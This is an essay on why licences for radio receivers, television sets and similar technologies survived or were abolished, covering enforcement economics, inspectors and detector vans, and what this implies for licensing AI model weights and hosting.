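# Why licences for radios, receivers and encryption collapsed or survived, and what this means for licensing AI models

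## What a licence needs in order to be enforced

A licence is a permission that the law requires before someone may own, use, sell, publish or export something. Over the past century or so, governments have required licences for radio receivers, radio transmitters and the export of encryption. In the 2020s they have debated, and in some places adopted, similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI) models and the chips that run them. Some of the older licences lasted, but governments abandoned others or cut them back to a small part of what they once covered, often after the licensed thing had become cheap and common.

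In law, a licence starts from a ban. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Ruhl and Biber, 2014) describes the usual arrangement, in which a legislature prohibits an activity by statute, then lets an agency authorise it on terms the agency sets. Writing again under the same title, Biber and Ruhl (2016) distinguish the "specific permit", which an agency drafts for one applicant after studying the case, from the "general permit", which it issues for a whole category of activity without considering a particular applicant. A general permit for everyone who follows certain rules is also called a licence by rule. According to a review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, general permits suit activities in which many people each do a little harm. So once a device is in millions of homes, a licence by rule is one natural replacement for individual licences, because it keeps the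 rules in force without the paperwork.

### What states license, and what for

A state can require a licence for several different activities. It can license owning a device, so that keeping an unlicensed set is an offence even if no one switches it on, or it can license only the device's use. It can license making or selling devices, which moves the duty from millions of owners to a much smaller number of firms. A common form of this is equipment authorisation, the approval of a device model before it goes on sale. A state can also require permission before someone publishes technical information. Finally, it can impose export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad.

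India lost revenue because its law covered using a wireless set but not owning one. The Indian Telegraph Act gave the government power only over the establishment, maintenance and working of wireless apparatus, so officials had to find an unlicensed set and then prove that someone had worked it. The statement of objects attached to *The Indian Wireless Telegraphy Act, 1933* described the lost revenue as "considerable". The 1933 Act made unlicensed possession an offence, so officials no longer had to prove use, though they still had to find the set.

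The Indian licence was meant to raise money to help fund the state broadcasting service. Other licences are meant to prevent harm, for example by keeping strong encryption from hostile governments. Others share out something scarce, such as radio frequencies, because two nearby stations using the same frequency at once interfere with each other. Many licences serve more than one of these purposes, and it is not always clear which one a government cares about most.

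The purpose of a licence determines how high an evasion rate it can tolerate. The evasion rate is the share of those who need a licence but do not have one. In Austria in 2005, 7.9 per cent of households had not registered for the television and radio fee, although only about 1 per cent owned neither a television nor a radio (Berger, Fellner-Röhling and colleagues, 2016, *Higher taxes, more evasion?*). The fee still raised about 650 million euros. If a licence exists to raise money, evasion at that level loses only a similar share of the revenue. If it is meant to prevent a grave harm that one person can cause, a single evader among ten million licence holders may be enough to defeat it. Licences for radio frequencies fall somewhere in between, because an unlicensed transmitter usually spoils reception only for the people around it.

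### The deterrence model

The standard economic account of why people obey such rules goes back to Becker (1968), *Crime and punishment*, which treats the chance of conviction and the size and form of the punishment as public choices, made partly through spending on police and courts. Stigler (1974), *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives a simple example in which a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100.

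Applied to a licence, the model needs three quantities. Let f be the yearly fee, p the yearly chance that inspectors catch an owner who has not paid, and F the fine. An owner who weighs only cost will pay when

f < p × F.

F has to include everything that a caught evader loses. In Berger and colleagues' version for Austria, the evader owes the unpaid fee f as well as a fine s, so F is f + s and the condition becomes f < p × (f + s).

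Suppose the authority can make a fixed number of random checks each year, C, and every check on an unlicensed set ends in a fine. With N sets in the country, p is C / N. The fine at which paying and evading cost the same is then f × N / C, so it grows in proportion to the number of sets.

An invented example gives a sense of the scale. The authority makes 10,000 checks a year and the fee is 2.

| Sets in the country | Yearly chance of a check | Expected loss with a fine of 20 | Fine needed to break even |
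|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 2.00 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.20 | 200 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 1,000 |

With 100,000 sets, a fine of 20 is just enough to deter evasion. With 5 million sets, the expected loss from the same fine is only a fiftieth of the fee, so the authority must either raise the fine to 1,000, which is 500 times the fee, or make 500,000 checks a year.

Stigler gives reasons to doubt both remedies, more enforcement and heavier fines. Enforcement is expensive, so a society buys only as much as it thinks it can afford. Heavy fines look cheaper, but they give offenders less reason to stop at small offences. A thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take 5,000. The state will also punish some innocent people, and a mistaken fine of 1,000 does more harm than one of 20.

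Random checks are the worst case, however, because an authority with a good register can ignore the people who have paid. Austria's fee office compared residence records with its own list of payers, wrote to the households missing from the list, and sent inspectors to those that did not answer. In the average municipality in 2005, inspectors registered 1.2 per cent of all households at the door. Only 4.5 per cent of households were still unregistered towards the end of that year, so an evader's risk of being caught was roughly one in five.

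This advantage depends on most people paying. In the earlier example of 5 million sets, if officials know which owners have no licence and spend all 10,000 checks on them, a fine of 100 makes an evader's expected loss exceed the fee of 2 only while there are fewer than 500,000 evaders. Above that number, evasion is cheaper, so more owners stop paying and the risk to each evader falls further. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a study of crime control, calls this enforcement swamping. Because each offender's risk falls as offending spreads, the same laws and budget can support either a low or a high rate of offending. Kleiman recommends concentrating enforcement on one place or group at a time, warning the people concerned in advance, and moving on once they comply.

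The model fits the Austrian evidence on actual licence payers fairly well. Part of the fee there was a state tax, so neighbouring municipalities on either side of a state border could face different fees under the same enforcement. Berger and colleagues found that the fee rose on average by about 18 per cent at these borders, from 206 to 243 euros a year, and that evasion rose by 5 percentage points, a large response to a difference of 37 euros.

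The chance of detection, or at least the perceived chance, also matters. For *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2013) worked with the fee office, which wrote to a random 95 per cent of a sample of more than 50,000 suspected evaders. Within 50 days, 7.7 per cent of the recipients had registered, against 0.8 per cent of those who were sent no letter. Adding a paragraph that stressed the risk of an inspection raised registration by about one percentage point, even though the procedure it described applied to everyone who failed to reply. Fellner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the letters' overall effect probably came from the reminder and the postage-paid form, but a separate survey showed that receiving any such letter raised people's estimate of the risk.

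### What the model leaves out

Among other things, the model leaves out habit. It assumes that every owner redoes the calculation each year, but few people do. Six months after the Austrian letters were sent, only 2.36 per cent of the people who had registered in response had cancelled. To cancel, a household had to state that it no longer had a set, although people who moved house could simply not register at the new address. A licence that renews automatically is therefore easier to sustain than one that people must remember to buy.

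People also obey because they think they ought to. *What Deters Crime?*, a comparison of sanctions across countries, describes a survey on tax evasion, theft and drunk driving in which both legal sanctions and respondents' own moral sanctions deterred them. Berger and colleagues allow for this with a random term in their equation for a household's willingness to comply. Authorities struggle to increase that willingness on demand, at least among people who already evade; an appeal to fairness had no effect in the letter experiment. But compliance does seem to spread between neighbours. In *Enforcement Spillovers*, Rincke and Traxler (2011) isolated the effect of inspections by using snowfall, which keeps inspectors at home. They found that every three detections led, on average, to one more household complying. Francesco Drago, Friederike Mengel and Traxler later found that the effect of the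 letters also spread to neighbours who had not received one, according to the Hertie School's summary of their work, *Contagious compliance*.

The inequality also leaves out what the holder gains from a licence. Some licences bring benefits, such as an exclusive frequency, a recognised qualification, or the right to sell openly to customers who would avoid an illegal supplier. If the holder values these benefits at b, the net cost of complying is f minus b, and where b exceeds f the holder would want the licence even if nobody checked.

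Complaints may matter most, because they change how p varies with the number of devices. Stigler points out that the state leaves much of the detection of minor offences to their victims. Where an offence has a victim nearby, each new offender brings new informants, so the authority learns of more offences without making more checks, though it still has to act on what it learns. Neighbours have a reason to complain about a transmitter but not about a receiver, which is silent.

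### Gatekeepers

A state can put the duty on someone the owners need instead of pursuing the owners themselves. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined this strategy as gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. He started from a wider debate about third-party liability, which concerned accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposals to punish employers who hire immigrants without permission to work.

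Regulating the firms that make or import sets is attractive mostly because there are so few of them. If twenty firms make or import all 5 million sets in the invented country, 10,000 checks a year would allow 500 per firm. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few actors that a regulator can watch or stop all of them.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for using gatekeepers and applies them to the internet. The misconduct must be serious and of a kind that practicable penalties cannot deter. The gatekeepers must have too little reason to act on their own. They must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". And the law must be able to make them detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent customers.

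New technology tends to break the condition about market alternatives. Requiring shops to see a licence before they sell a radio controls who has radios only while buyers cannot get one second-hand, from abroad or as a kit of parts. Zittrain gives the example of file sharing. Early online services stored their users' messages and files on their own computers, so a court or an injured party had someone to approach. Peer-to-peer software let users' computers exchange files directly. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed such software, but Zittrain observes that the ruling had no practical effect on how people distributed and used such programs. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers, and perhaps to ask them for programs that could be recalled or altered after users had obtained them.

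Gatekeepers also differ in how much they have to know. In Kraakman's terms, as Zittrain explains them, a bouncer uses a simple test to decide whom to turn away, while a chaperone has a continuing relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. A shop that asks for a licence is a bouncer, and its influence ends at the sale.

### Model weights, training and hosting

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists largely of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of such models, describes weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what is needed to run a model in its definition of an open-weight model: the complete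 weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone who has these files and descriptions can copy them.

Training produces a model's weights. A developer feeds a very large amount of data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step. For the most capable models, this takes data centres full of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "compute" for the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to develop and run AI. Inference is the use of a finished model to produce an answer, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that went into training. Fine-tuning lies between the two and is a further round of training on additional data that adapts an existing model. People who could never afford to train a large model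 from scratch can often afford to fine-tune one.

Whether an AI model has a gatekeeper depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The provider keeps the weights and can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that hosting lets providers enforce consistent limits and monitor use, but that providers still see little of what customers finally do with the output.

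Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its users don't need the provider. Someone who runs the model at home needs no account and sends no requests that anyone else could read. Larger models need more memory, so not every model fits on a home machine, and Tse and colleagues say that the largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Users without such equipment can rent it from a cloud company. That makes the company a kind of gatekeeper, though it may know little about what runs on its computers.

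Publication also can't be undone. A developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied. Tse and colleagues add that users can remove a model's safety features by fine-tuning it, and that one altered copy can then spread to many people who couldn't have made it themselves. The evasion rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a licence meant to prevent harm is working. If a rule required permission to run such a model at home, 92 households in 100 could obey it, as they did with the Austrian fee, and it could still fail because one person in the other eight used the model to cause harm.

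## Radio receiver licences, 1904 to 1974

Britain began licensing wireless sets nearly twenty years before it had a regular broadcasting service. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 1904 required anyone who installed or operated wireless apparatus to hold a licence from the Postmaster-General, the minister in charge of the Post Office. Lord Stanley, then Postmaster-General, told the House of Commons that he wanted to make experiments as easy as possible (Hansard, the official report of debates in Parliament, 1904). Applicants who could prove that they wanted a licence for experiments paid no rent or royalty, and an MP was still asking the government to protect that concession in 1925 (Hansard, 1925).

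The Post Office vetted each applicant individually. It asked for evidence of British nationality and two character references, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for a surviving licence, *Experimental Form 1 (Licence to use Wireless Telegraph), 1905*. As late as April 1923, Francis Freeland, who was under 21, needed his father to apply for him. The Museum of Technology's *Wireless Telegraphy License 1923* describes his licence, which limited the aerial to 100 feet in height and 100 feet in length. Officials can vet a few thousand hobbyists this way, but by then tens of thousands of people were waiting for the Post Office to process their applications.

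### The home constructors, 1922 to 1925

Broadcasting caused the rush. The British Broadcasting Company, which a group of set manufacturers had formed, began a regular service in November 1922, and the government decided that listeners would pay for it through their licences. There were now two reception licences. Each cost 10 shillings (half a pound) a year, and the company received half of that. The experimental licence let its holder use any apparatus. The new broadcast licence, for people who only wanted to listen, covered only sets with the company's "B.B.C." mark. Any British manufacturer could join the company for £1 and have its sets marked, so the rule also kept out cheap foreign equipment. Some MPs had doubted beforehand that the government could enforce the rule. In Hansard (1922), one of them asks whether the Postmaster-General has enough inspectors to check that sets are all-British,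 and what extra inspectors would cost.

The scheme worked only if people bought their sets, and many built them instead. "A crystal and a hairpin are about all you require," the MP John Moore-Brabazon told the Commons in April 1923 (Hansard, 1923). Home-made sets had no mark, so their owners could not get broadcast licences. Most of these owners were not really experimenters, but thousands applied for experimental licences anyway. By 19 April another 33,000 applications were waiting, and the company estimated that 200,000 people were listening without any licence. The Postmaster-General, Sir William Joynson-Hicks, thought that nearly half a million people would take out a licence if they could get the kind they wanted.

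Joynson-Hicks was willing to license home constructors for the usual 10 shillings if they used British parts. His predecessor's agreement with the company required its consent, and the company asked for a fee of 20 shillings, with 15 for itself. He refused. The government's lawyers then advised him that he had to judge whether each applicant honestly meant to experiment, and that he must license those who did. He handed all 33,000 applications to his technical staff to sort. The Post Office would not yet sell home constructors the licence that the law required, but two days earlier he had promised not to prosecute those who had built their own sets until he could announce terms for them (Hansard, 1923).

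He also appointed the Sykes Committee, chaired by Sir Frederick Sykes, which reported that August. It recommended a single 10-shilling licence for any set, an end to the company's royalties on marked sets, and stronger powers against evasion. But the company still had its contract, so the two sides compromised in October. *The Story of Broadcasting in England* (1925), an article in the American magazine *Radio Broadcast*, sets out the terms. The 10-shilling licence for marked sets continued. A new constructor's licence cost 15 shillings, and its holder promised not to knowingly use foreign parts. Until the end of October, people who already had an unlicensed set could buy an "interim licence", also for 15 shillings, and about 200,000 did.

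Joynson-Hicks gave the February figures below in Hansard (1923), and those for December come from Hansard (1924).

| Date | Broadcast licences | Experimental licences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 1923 | 56,000 | about 30,000 | about 86,000 |
| 19 April 1923 | 87,561 | 35,385 | 122,946 |
| End of December 1923 | about 527,000 | about 58,000 | about 585,000 |
| October 1924 | – | – | nearly 1,000,000 |
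| February 1925 | – | – | 1,200,000 |

The Post Office issued about 405,000 of the broadcast licences in the last three months of 1923. By July 1924 the company was earning enough to give up the higher price, and a uniform 10-shilling licence began that month. The condition about British manufacture lapsed at the end of 1924, according to Radio Broadcast, which is also the source for the last two totals in the table.

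Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because broadcasting was new and popular, but the interim licences are harder to explain that way. Their buyers already had sets and faced little immediate risk of prosecution, yet they paid 50% more than the standard fee to become legal. Apparently, many of the 200,000 "infringers" had no licence because none covered their set, and fewer because they objected to paying. "It was the home constructor who spoiled the scheme", the magazine's editor wrote, introducing an earlier article by Brown. That scheme, the approval of sets, failed, but the duty to hold a licence survived for nearly fifty years.

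Australia tried a stricter system, which failed faster. From 1923 dealers sold "sealed" sets, fixed to the wavelength of one station, and listeners paid that station a subscription. According to Tully, in *Licence to... watch TV?*, the subscription cost 3 guineas (63 shillings), plus a 10-shilling licence fee, and people responded by building sets that could receive several stations. Only 1,400 listeners took out licences between August 1923 and June 1924, according to *Broadcast Listener Licences*, a history by an Australian radio amateur with the call sign VK5PAS. The government dropped the sealed sets in July 1924, and by the end of that year there were nearly 40,000 licences.

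The United States had none of these disputes, because it has licensed transmitters since 1912 but has never licensed listeners. American figures therefore helped in estimating how many British listeners were evading the licence. At the British rate of licences per person, the United States would have had nearly 4 million licences, but the usual estimates were that 5 to 6 million American households had a set. If sets were equally common in both countries, between a fifth and a third of British households with a set had no licence. The 1925 article in Radio Broadcast assumed that listening was more widespread in America, and concluded that the great majority of British listeners had paid.

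British listeners were paying for licences under a law that perhaps did not apply to them. Australia's *Wireless Telegraphy Act 1905* expressly prohibited unlicensed "receiving", with a penalty of up to £500 or five years in prison. The British Act was less clear, and by early 1925 critics were arguing that it covered only transmitters. No court had decided the point, and the Postmaster-General suspended prosecutions until Parliament could pass a new law. *Radio Broadcast*'s correspondent thought that some licences had been lost as a result but that most people would go on paying. In 1930 Britain had about 3 million licences.

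### Why a receiver is hard to find

A transmitter works by sending out a signal, so anyone with a directional aerial can locate it by taking bearings from two places and finding where the lines cross.

A crystal set emits almost nothing that an inspector could use to locate it. Its aerial picks up radio waves, a coil selects one wavelength, and a crystal touching a fine wire lets current through mainly in one direction, which leaves a signal that headphones can turn into sound. All the power comes from the broadcasting station. The aerial re-radiates a little of what it absorbs, but on the station's own wavelength, where the station's signal drowns it out. An inspector could still spot the aerial itself, since these sets work best with a long wire outdoors.

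Sets with valves, the glass tubes that amplified signals before transistors, were sometimes easier to notice. Many used "reaction", which feeds part of the amplified signal back to the input to strengthen it. If the user turned the reaction up too far, the set oscillated and became a small transmitter, which spoiled the neighbours' reception. Moore-Brabazon's main worry in 1923 was that the Post Office would license 100,000 inexperienced people to use reaction.

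Many later radios contained a weak oscillator that leaked a little of its signal. Australian officers had a device to detect this signal, according to Australian OTR's *Radio Receiver Licences*, a page by enthusiasts for old radio programmes. The device was not very reliable and could not detect crystal sets, and officers could not tell from outside whether a house had more than one radio.

W. J. Wilson recalls in *Remember When We Had Private Receiving Station Licences?* that Canada's Department of Transport fitted inspectors' cars with loop aerials to trace sources of interference, and that the public wrongly believed the aerials could find unlicensed radios. When such a car reached a small town, people warned each other, locked their doors and hid their radios, so some inspectors took the loops off.

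### Inspectors, lists and fines

Canadian inspectors could not detect radio sets, so they relied on paperwork. Dealers had to send the name and address of everyone who bought a radio to an office in Ottawa. This made the dealers gatekeepers of a sort, although they did not have to turn anyone away. The office also drew up lists of licence holders by district. Each year from July until well into the autumn, inspectors went along the streets with these lists and called at any house that was not on them. Wilson says the trick was to get the occupant to show them the radio and to make sure it worked. If Ottawa confirmed that there was no licence, the minister had to authorise the prosecution, and the inspector then prepared the case and presented it in court. Some inspectors had as many as 500 cases, and one took the Minister of Transport to court for a fine.

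All this was for a receiver licence that cost $2.50 a year, or $2.00 for a battery set. Wilson puts the number of other radio licences in the country at barely 10,000.

The number of licences also kept growing elsewhere. Australia had nearly 300,000 at the end of 1929, when about a fifth of households held one, and 1,102,315 at the end of 1938, or about two-thirds of households by VK5PAS's estimate. New Zealand had 179,259 in March 1936, according to the Press Association's *Radio License Fee*. In 1950 Britain had 11.8 million sound-only licences, which covered radio but not television.

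The fines were mostly too small to explain this. An Australian court could impose up to £20 in the 1930s, but Australian OTR gives the usual penalty for a first offence as £2 (40 shillings) plus costs. The Taranaki Daily News' *Wireless License Fees* (1934) gives the yearly fee as 24 shillings in 1934. Even if a convicted owner also had to pay the missing fee, they would lose only 64 shillings before court costs, so evasion was cheaper unless the yearly chance of conviction was above one in three. Inspectors are unlikely to have caught anywhere near that share of evaders. Perhaps people feared the maximum fine or overestimated the risk, but many must have paid out of habit or because they thought they should.

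Enforcement also took time that the fines barely made up for. At one New Zealand court sitting in 1945, the magistrate dealt with more than 22 cases and imposed 18 fines, and the Auckland Star's *Unlicensed Radios* (1945) mentions how much the inspectors' travel had cost the department.

### Second sets, cars and portables

Canada charged for every set, so a family with radios in the kitchen, living room and car needed three licences. Wilson remembers this as one of the things people resented most. It also made the inspectors' lists of licensed addresses less useful. An inspector who called only at addresses missing from the list would never find unlicensed extra sets in houses that had one licence, so the authority could no longer save effort by ignoring people who had paid.

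A licence for each address avoids that problem but does not cover car radios. Australia's 1953 licence form had a separate class for them, and Britain also required a licence for them. In 1969 an MP asked the minister responsible, John Stonehouse, what more he would do about people who evaded the car radio licence. Stonehouse replied that existing enforcement would continue but he would introduce nothing new, because he had already announced the end of radio-only licences (Hansard, 1969).

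Transistors made radios small and cheap to run from batteries. In New Zealand, they gave young people their own sets, which they could take outdoors in the summer, according to *The NZBC and the introduction of television* in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. Inspectors who called at homes had little chance of finding a radio that its owner had taken out. Transistors don't explain every case, since Canada gave up its licence in 1953, the year before the first transistor radio went on sale.

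### The four abolitions

Canada's finance minister, Douglas Abbott, announced that change in his budget speech of 19 February, which appears in the House of Commons' *The Budget* (1953). The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) was starting a television service and needed about $6 million for it in the coming year. Abbott decided to give the CBC the proceeds of an existing 15 per cent excise tax on television sets and picture tubes. He then did the same with the tax on radios and dropped the licence fee. A royal commission had recommended keeping the fee, but he now considered it "uneconomical to collect such a small individual fee" from so many families if there was a satisfactory alternative. Listeners would save a little over $6 million, equivalent to about 2.5 million licences at $2.50 each, and the government would save $700,000 in collection costs.

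The state collected the excise tax when sets were made or imported, so it did not need inspectors to visit homes. To close a gap, Abbott also proposed that returning tourists no longer be allowed to bring in a television duty-free as baggage. The tax's weakness was that people paid it only once, when they bought a set, while the licence brought in money every year. Abbott called the tax satisfactory "at least for the next few years".

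In Britain, fewer households bought radio licences as television spread, because those with a television bought a combined licence that covered both. Stonehouse said in a debate reported in Hansard that the number of sound-only licences had fallen from 11.8 million to 1.5 million by late 1969, and that the people still paying included the old and the poor. He planned to abolish the radio licence and raise the combined fee by 10 shillings, which would leave the BBC about £5.5 million a year better off. At £1.25 each, the remaining radio licences were worth just under £2 million, out of a BBC income of £93 million. The licence ended on 1 February 1971, two months earlier than he had announced, according to Hansard (1971).

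New Zealand also ended its radio fee in 1971, but the reason is less clear, as Te Ara gives only the date. The Press' *Radio, TV Licences* (1971) reports that in March of that year the chairman of the New Zealand Broadcasting Corporation pointed out that the radio fee had not increased for 46 years while costs were rising, and hinted at higher fees. The Press' *Licensing By Computer* (1970) describes the Post Office's preparations to send bills and reminders to all radio and television licence holders by computer. That ought to have made the radio fee cheaper to collect, so rising collection costs are at best a partial explanation. New Zealand kept its television fee, as Britain did, and may have had similar reasons.

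Australia went furthest. Gough Whitlam's government abolished both radio and television licences on 18 September 1974 and funded the national broadcaster from general taxation instead. Tully attributes the decision to long-standing complaints that the fee fell unfairly across the community, and to the high cost of enforcing it. The Australian Parliament's *Broadcasting and Television Act 1974* provided refunds for licences that started on or after that date, but people who had renewed shortly before it missed out. One woman told a television reporter that "it just doesn't pay to be honest". The next government considered reintroducing a television fee, at $70 for a colour set, but dropped the idea after strong opposition.

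### Why governments gave up the fee

The evidence that evasion ended radio licences is fairly weak. The BBC (1971) put its losses at about £6 million a year, against roughly £100 million collected. That estimate covered all licences, and Britain kept the television licence, which accounted for most of the money. No one knew the true number of evaders, though, and official figures could have been too low. Evasion did help to end a licence in Hong Kong, although that was for television. *Television Licence Fees To Be Abolished* (1971) reported that the government there expected to collect less than half of what owners legally owed and proposed abolishing the fee from April 1972.

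Critics complained about the cost of collecting licence fees. In Hansard (1969), a Conservative speaker attacks "the costly inefficiency of collecting the fees". But collection took a modest share of the fee. New Zealand's Post Office kept 2 shillings of each 30-shilling fee in 1934, or about 7 per cent. The share was about 11 per cent in Canada in 1953 and about 5 per cent in Britain by 1970. Governments had tolerated costs on this scale for decades, although the costs became harder to justify where the fee stayed fixed while wages rose.

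The complaint about unfairness was stronger in 1971 than in 1931. A flat fee always takes a larger share of a small income, but once most households had moved to a combined licence, the separate radio fee fell mainly on people who could not afford a television or did not want one. It also raised very little.

The clearest change before Canada and Britain abolished their licences was that each government had found another source of revenue. Canada had its excise tax and Britain had a growing number of television licences, and in both cases the minister announced the replacement in the same speech or plan as the abolition. Evasion and collection costs, by contrast, had existed since the 1920s. Australia fits this explanation less well because general taxation had always been available, so complaints about fairness and policing probably mattered more there.

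Widespread radio ownership alone did not end any of these licences quickly. Two-thirds of Australian households had a licence by 1938, and the system lasted another 36 years. Museums Victoria judges that it raised money relatively effectively for over half a century. Britain's licence lasted 47 years after the crisis there over home-made sets.

Even in 1974, Australia stopped requiring permission only for receivers, and anyone who wanted to transmit still needed it. Under the new Act, putting up, keeping or using a receiver no longer breached the Wireless Telegraphy Act, but the definition of a receiver excluded any appliance that could also transmit.

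## The television licence since 1946

Britain ended its separate radio licence in 1971 but kept the television licence, which raised nearly £3.9 billion in 2025–26, according to the BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026). The television licence began on 1 June 1946, when it cost £2 a year and covered a single black-and-white channel. By the time a detector van now held by the Science Museum Group was in service, there were 12 million licences at £4 each, according to the museum's catalogue entry, *Post Office Television Detector Van*.

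Money is the simplest explanation for the television licence's survival. By 1971 the combined licence for television and radio brought in nearly all of the BBC's licence income, and the government had nothing ready to replace it. But Britain could have given up the licence, as Australia did in 1974. The licence probably also survived because British officials could keep track of televisions much more easily than radios.

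### Finding the sets

Early televisions were heavy and expensive, ran on mains electricity and usually needed an outdoor aerial. Families rarely moved them out of the house, so one licence could cover each address and officials could keep their records by address.

The Science Museum Group notes that the authorities more often found television owners through sellers than through detector vans. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 1967 required anyone who sold or rented out a television to report the customer's name and address. Like Canada's radio dealers, shops could still sell to people without a licence. Parliament ended the reporting requirement in 2013. By then people could watch live programmes on phones and laptops, which dealers had never had to report.

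The BBC has run the system since 1991, through contractors who work under the name TV Licensing. They compare a database of addresses with the list of licences, write to unlicensed addresses, and send officers if nobody replies. Officers have no power to force their way in. If the occupier refuses to cooperate, TV Licensing can ask a magistrate for a search warrant, perhaps citing a satellite dish on the roof as evidence (Hackaday, *TV Detector Vans Once Prowled The Streets Of England*, 2021).

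Evading the licence fee is a crime, with a maximum fine of £1,000. Licence cases once made up about one in eight cases in magistrates' courts, according to Full Fact's *Do TV licence offences account for one in ten court cases?*, but they took little time because courts handled them in bulk and few defendants attended.

### What the detector vans could do

The Post Office unveiled its first television detector van on 1 February 1952. A television of that period drew its picture line by line with a beam of electrons, and coils around the tube steered the beam with a changing magnetic field. British sets drew 405 lines 25 times a second, so the field repeated 10,125 times a second. The van's loop aerials picked up a signal at twice that frequency, 20.25 kHz, and its equipment mixed this with a 19.25 kHz signal of its own. The operator heard the 1 kHz difference as a tone.

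This method ran into difficulties after a second, commercial channel began broadcasting in 1955. cool386's *Television Detector Vans*, a technical history based on journals of the period, describes a replacement in use by 1963. It detected the set's local oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal for the set to mix with the incoming broadcast. The signal's frequency depends on the channel, so in principle the van's crew could tell which channel people were watching as well as where. The method still worked on the newer sets of the late 1960s.

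The vans were therefore real and the physics was sound, but it is unclear how many evaders they found. In 2008 the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputes over access to official records, let the BBC withhold data on how often it used the vans and how well they worked (ICO, 2008). The BBC later admitted that it had never presented detection evidence in court, according to *BBC Confirm Detector Vans Never Used in Court* (2011) on the TV Licensing Blog, which campaigns against TV Licensing. The vans may still have helped catch evaders, because the BBC mainly used them to support applications for warrants. If a search then found a working television, prosecutors relied on that as evidence instead.

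Flat screens have no deflection coils, and it is unclear what a van could pick up from a phone or laptop. Still, in 2016 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that BBC staff had shown its auditors in controlled conditions that they could detect viewing on "a range of non-TV devices". ISPreview's *No BBC probably can not snoop WiFi via TV detector vans* (2016) quotes this paragraph of the report and points out that it doesn't mention wifi, although newspapers had reported that the vans could spy on home networks. A controlled demonstration is also weak evidence that the method would work in a street full of flats. TV Licensing would not explain the method, saying that details would help evaders.

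Secrecy also helps deterrence, and a single van could worry a whole street. The TV Licensing Blog (2011) quotes the BBC as relying on "the public perception that detector vans could be used at any time". It is hard to say how much difference this made. The warning about inspections in the Austrian letters had only a small effect, but a van with aerials on its roof is more memorable than a letter and may have had a larger one.

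### From owning a set to watching a programme

For decades, the offence was fairly easy to prove. The law required a licence to install or use a television receiver, and a television plugged into an aerial was good evidence of both. Owning a television did not itself require a licence, but most households that owned one also used it.

The Communications Act 2003 kept the words "installed or used", and regulations made the following year defined a television receiver by its purpose, as any device installed or used to receive programmes at the same time, or nearly the same time, as the public. People therefore need a licence to watch a live football match on a laptop, but not to use a television only for games. One licence covers every device in the household, which avoids the trouble Canada had with second radios.

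This definition left out programmes that people watched after the broadcast. In September 2016 the government extended the licence requirement to on-demand BBC programmes on iPlayer, the BBC's online service. The requirement still doesn't cover other on-demand services, so a household can watch films on Netflix without a licence but needs one to watch a live sports event there.

Britain moved from licensing possession to licensing use, the reverse of India's change in 1933. Possession was no longer a good guide to who should need a licence, because many other devices could show television and many television sets were used for other things. But an officer who sees a screen through the window now has little evidence of an offence. Unless the officer arrives during a live programme, the case is likely to depend on what the occupier admits. The BBC says enforcement is getting harder and fewer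 visits now lead to a formal interview or a licence sale.

The separate licence for black-and-white televisions survives from the older system. It costs £60.50 in 2026–27, compared with £180 for the ordinary licence, according to the UK government's *Cost of TV licence fee set for 2026/27*.

### Evasion and enforcement in 2025–26

The BBC and its auditors give these figures for the past three financial years.

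| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences in force at year end | 24.10m | 23.79m | 23.25m |
| Households watching content that needs a licence | 91.45% | 89.96% | 87.22% |
| Estimated evasion rate | 12.04% | 12.29% | 11.93% |
| "No licence needed" declarations | 3.29m | 3.64m | 3.70m |
| Net licence income | £3,660m | £3,843m | £3,879m |

Evasion fell slightly in the last year, but this is not a success for enforcement. The BBC estimates how many places need a licence, partly from a panel of 7,000 households, and compares the result with the number of licences. People who stop watching live television and iPlayer no longer need a licence, so those who had none stop counting as evaders. The fall is also smaller than the stated margin of error, half a percentage point either way. Licence income rose only because the price of a licence went up.

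Evasion cost the BBC about £525 million in 2025–26. Collection cost £190.5 million, or 4.9 per cent of licence income, up from 4.3 per cent a year earlier but close to the share in 1970. TV Licensing's officers made 1.84 million visits. In the calendar year 2025, courts convicted 16,489 people, 35.5 per cent fewer than in 2024.

At the 2025–26 price of £174.50, the lost £525 million represents about 3 million unpaid licences, so roughly one evader in 180 was convicted in a year. Even if every court had imposed the maximum fine of £1,000, the expected fine would have been about £5.50, or 3 per cent of the fee. A conviction has other consequences, and many people whom officers catch avoid court by buying a licence, but the expected fine is so far below the fee that fear of being fined can't explain why about 88 per cent of those who need a licence have one. Direct debits, habit and a belief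 that people ought to pay probably account for much of this compliance.

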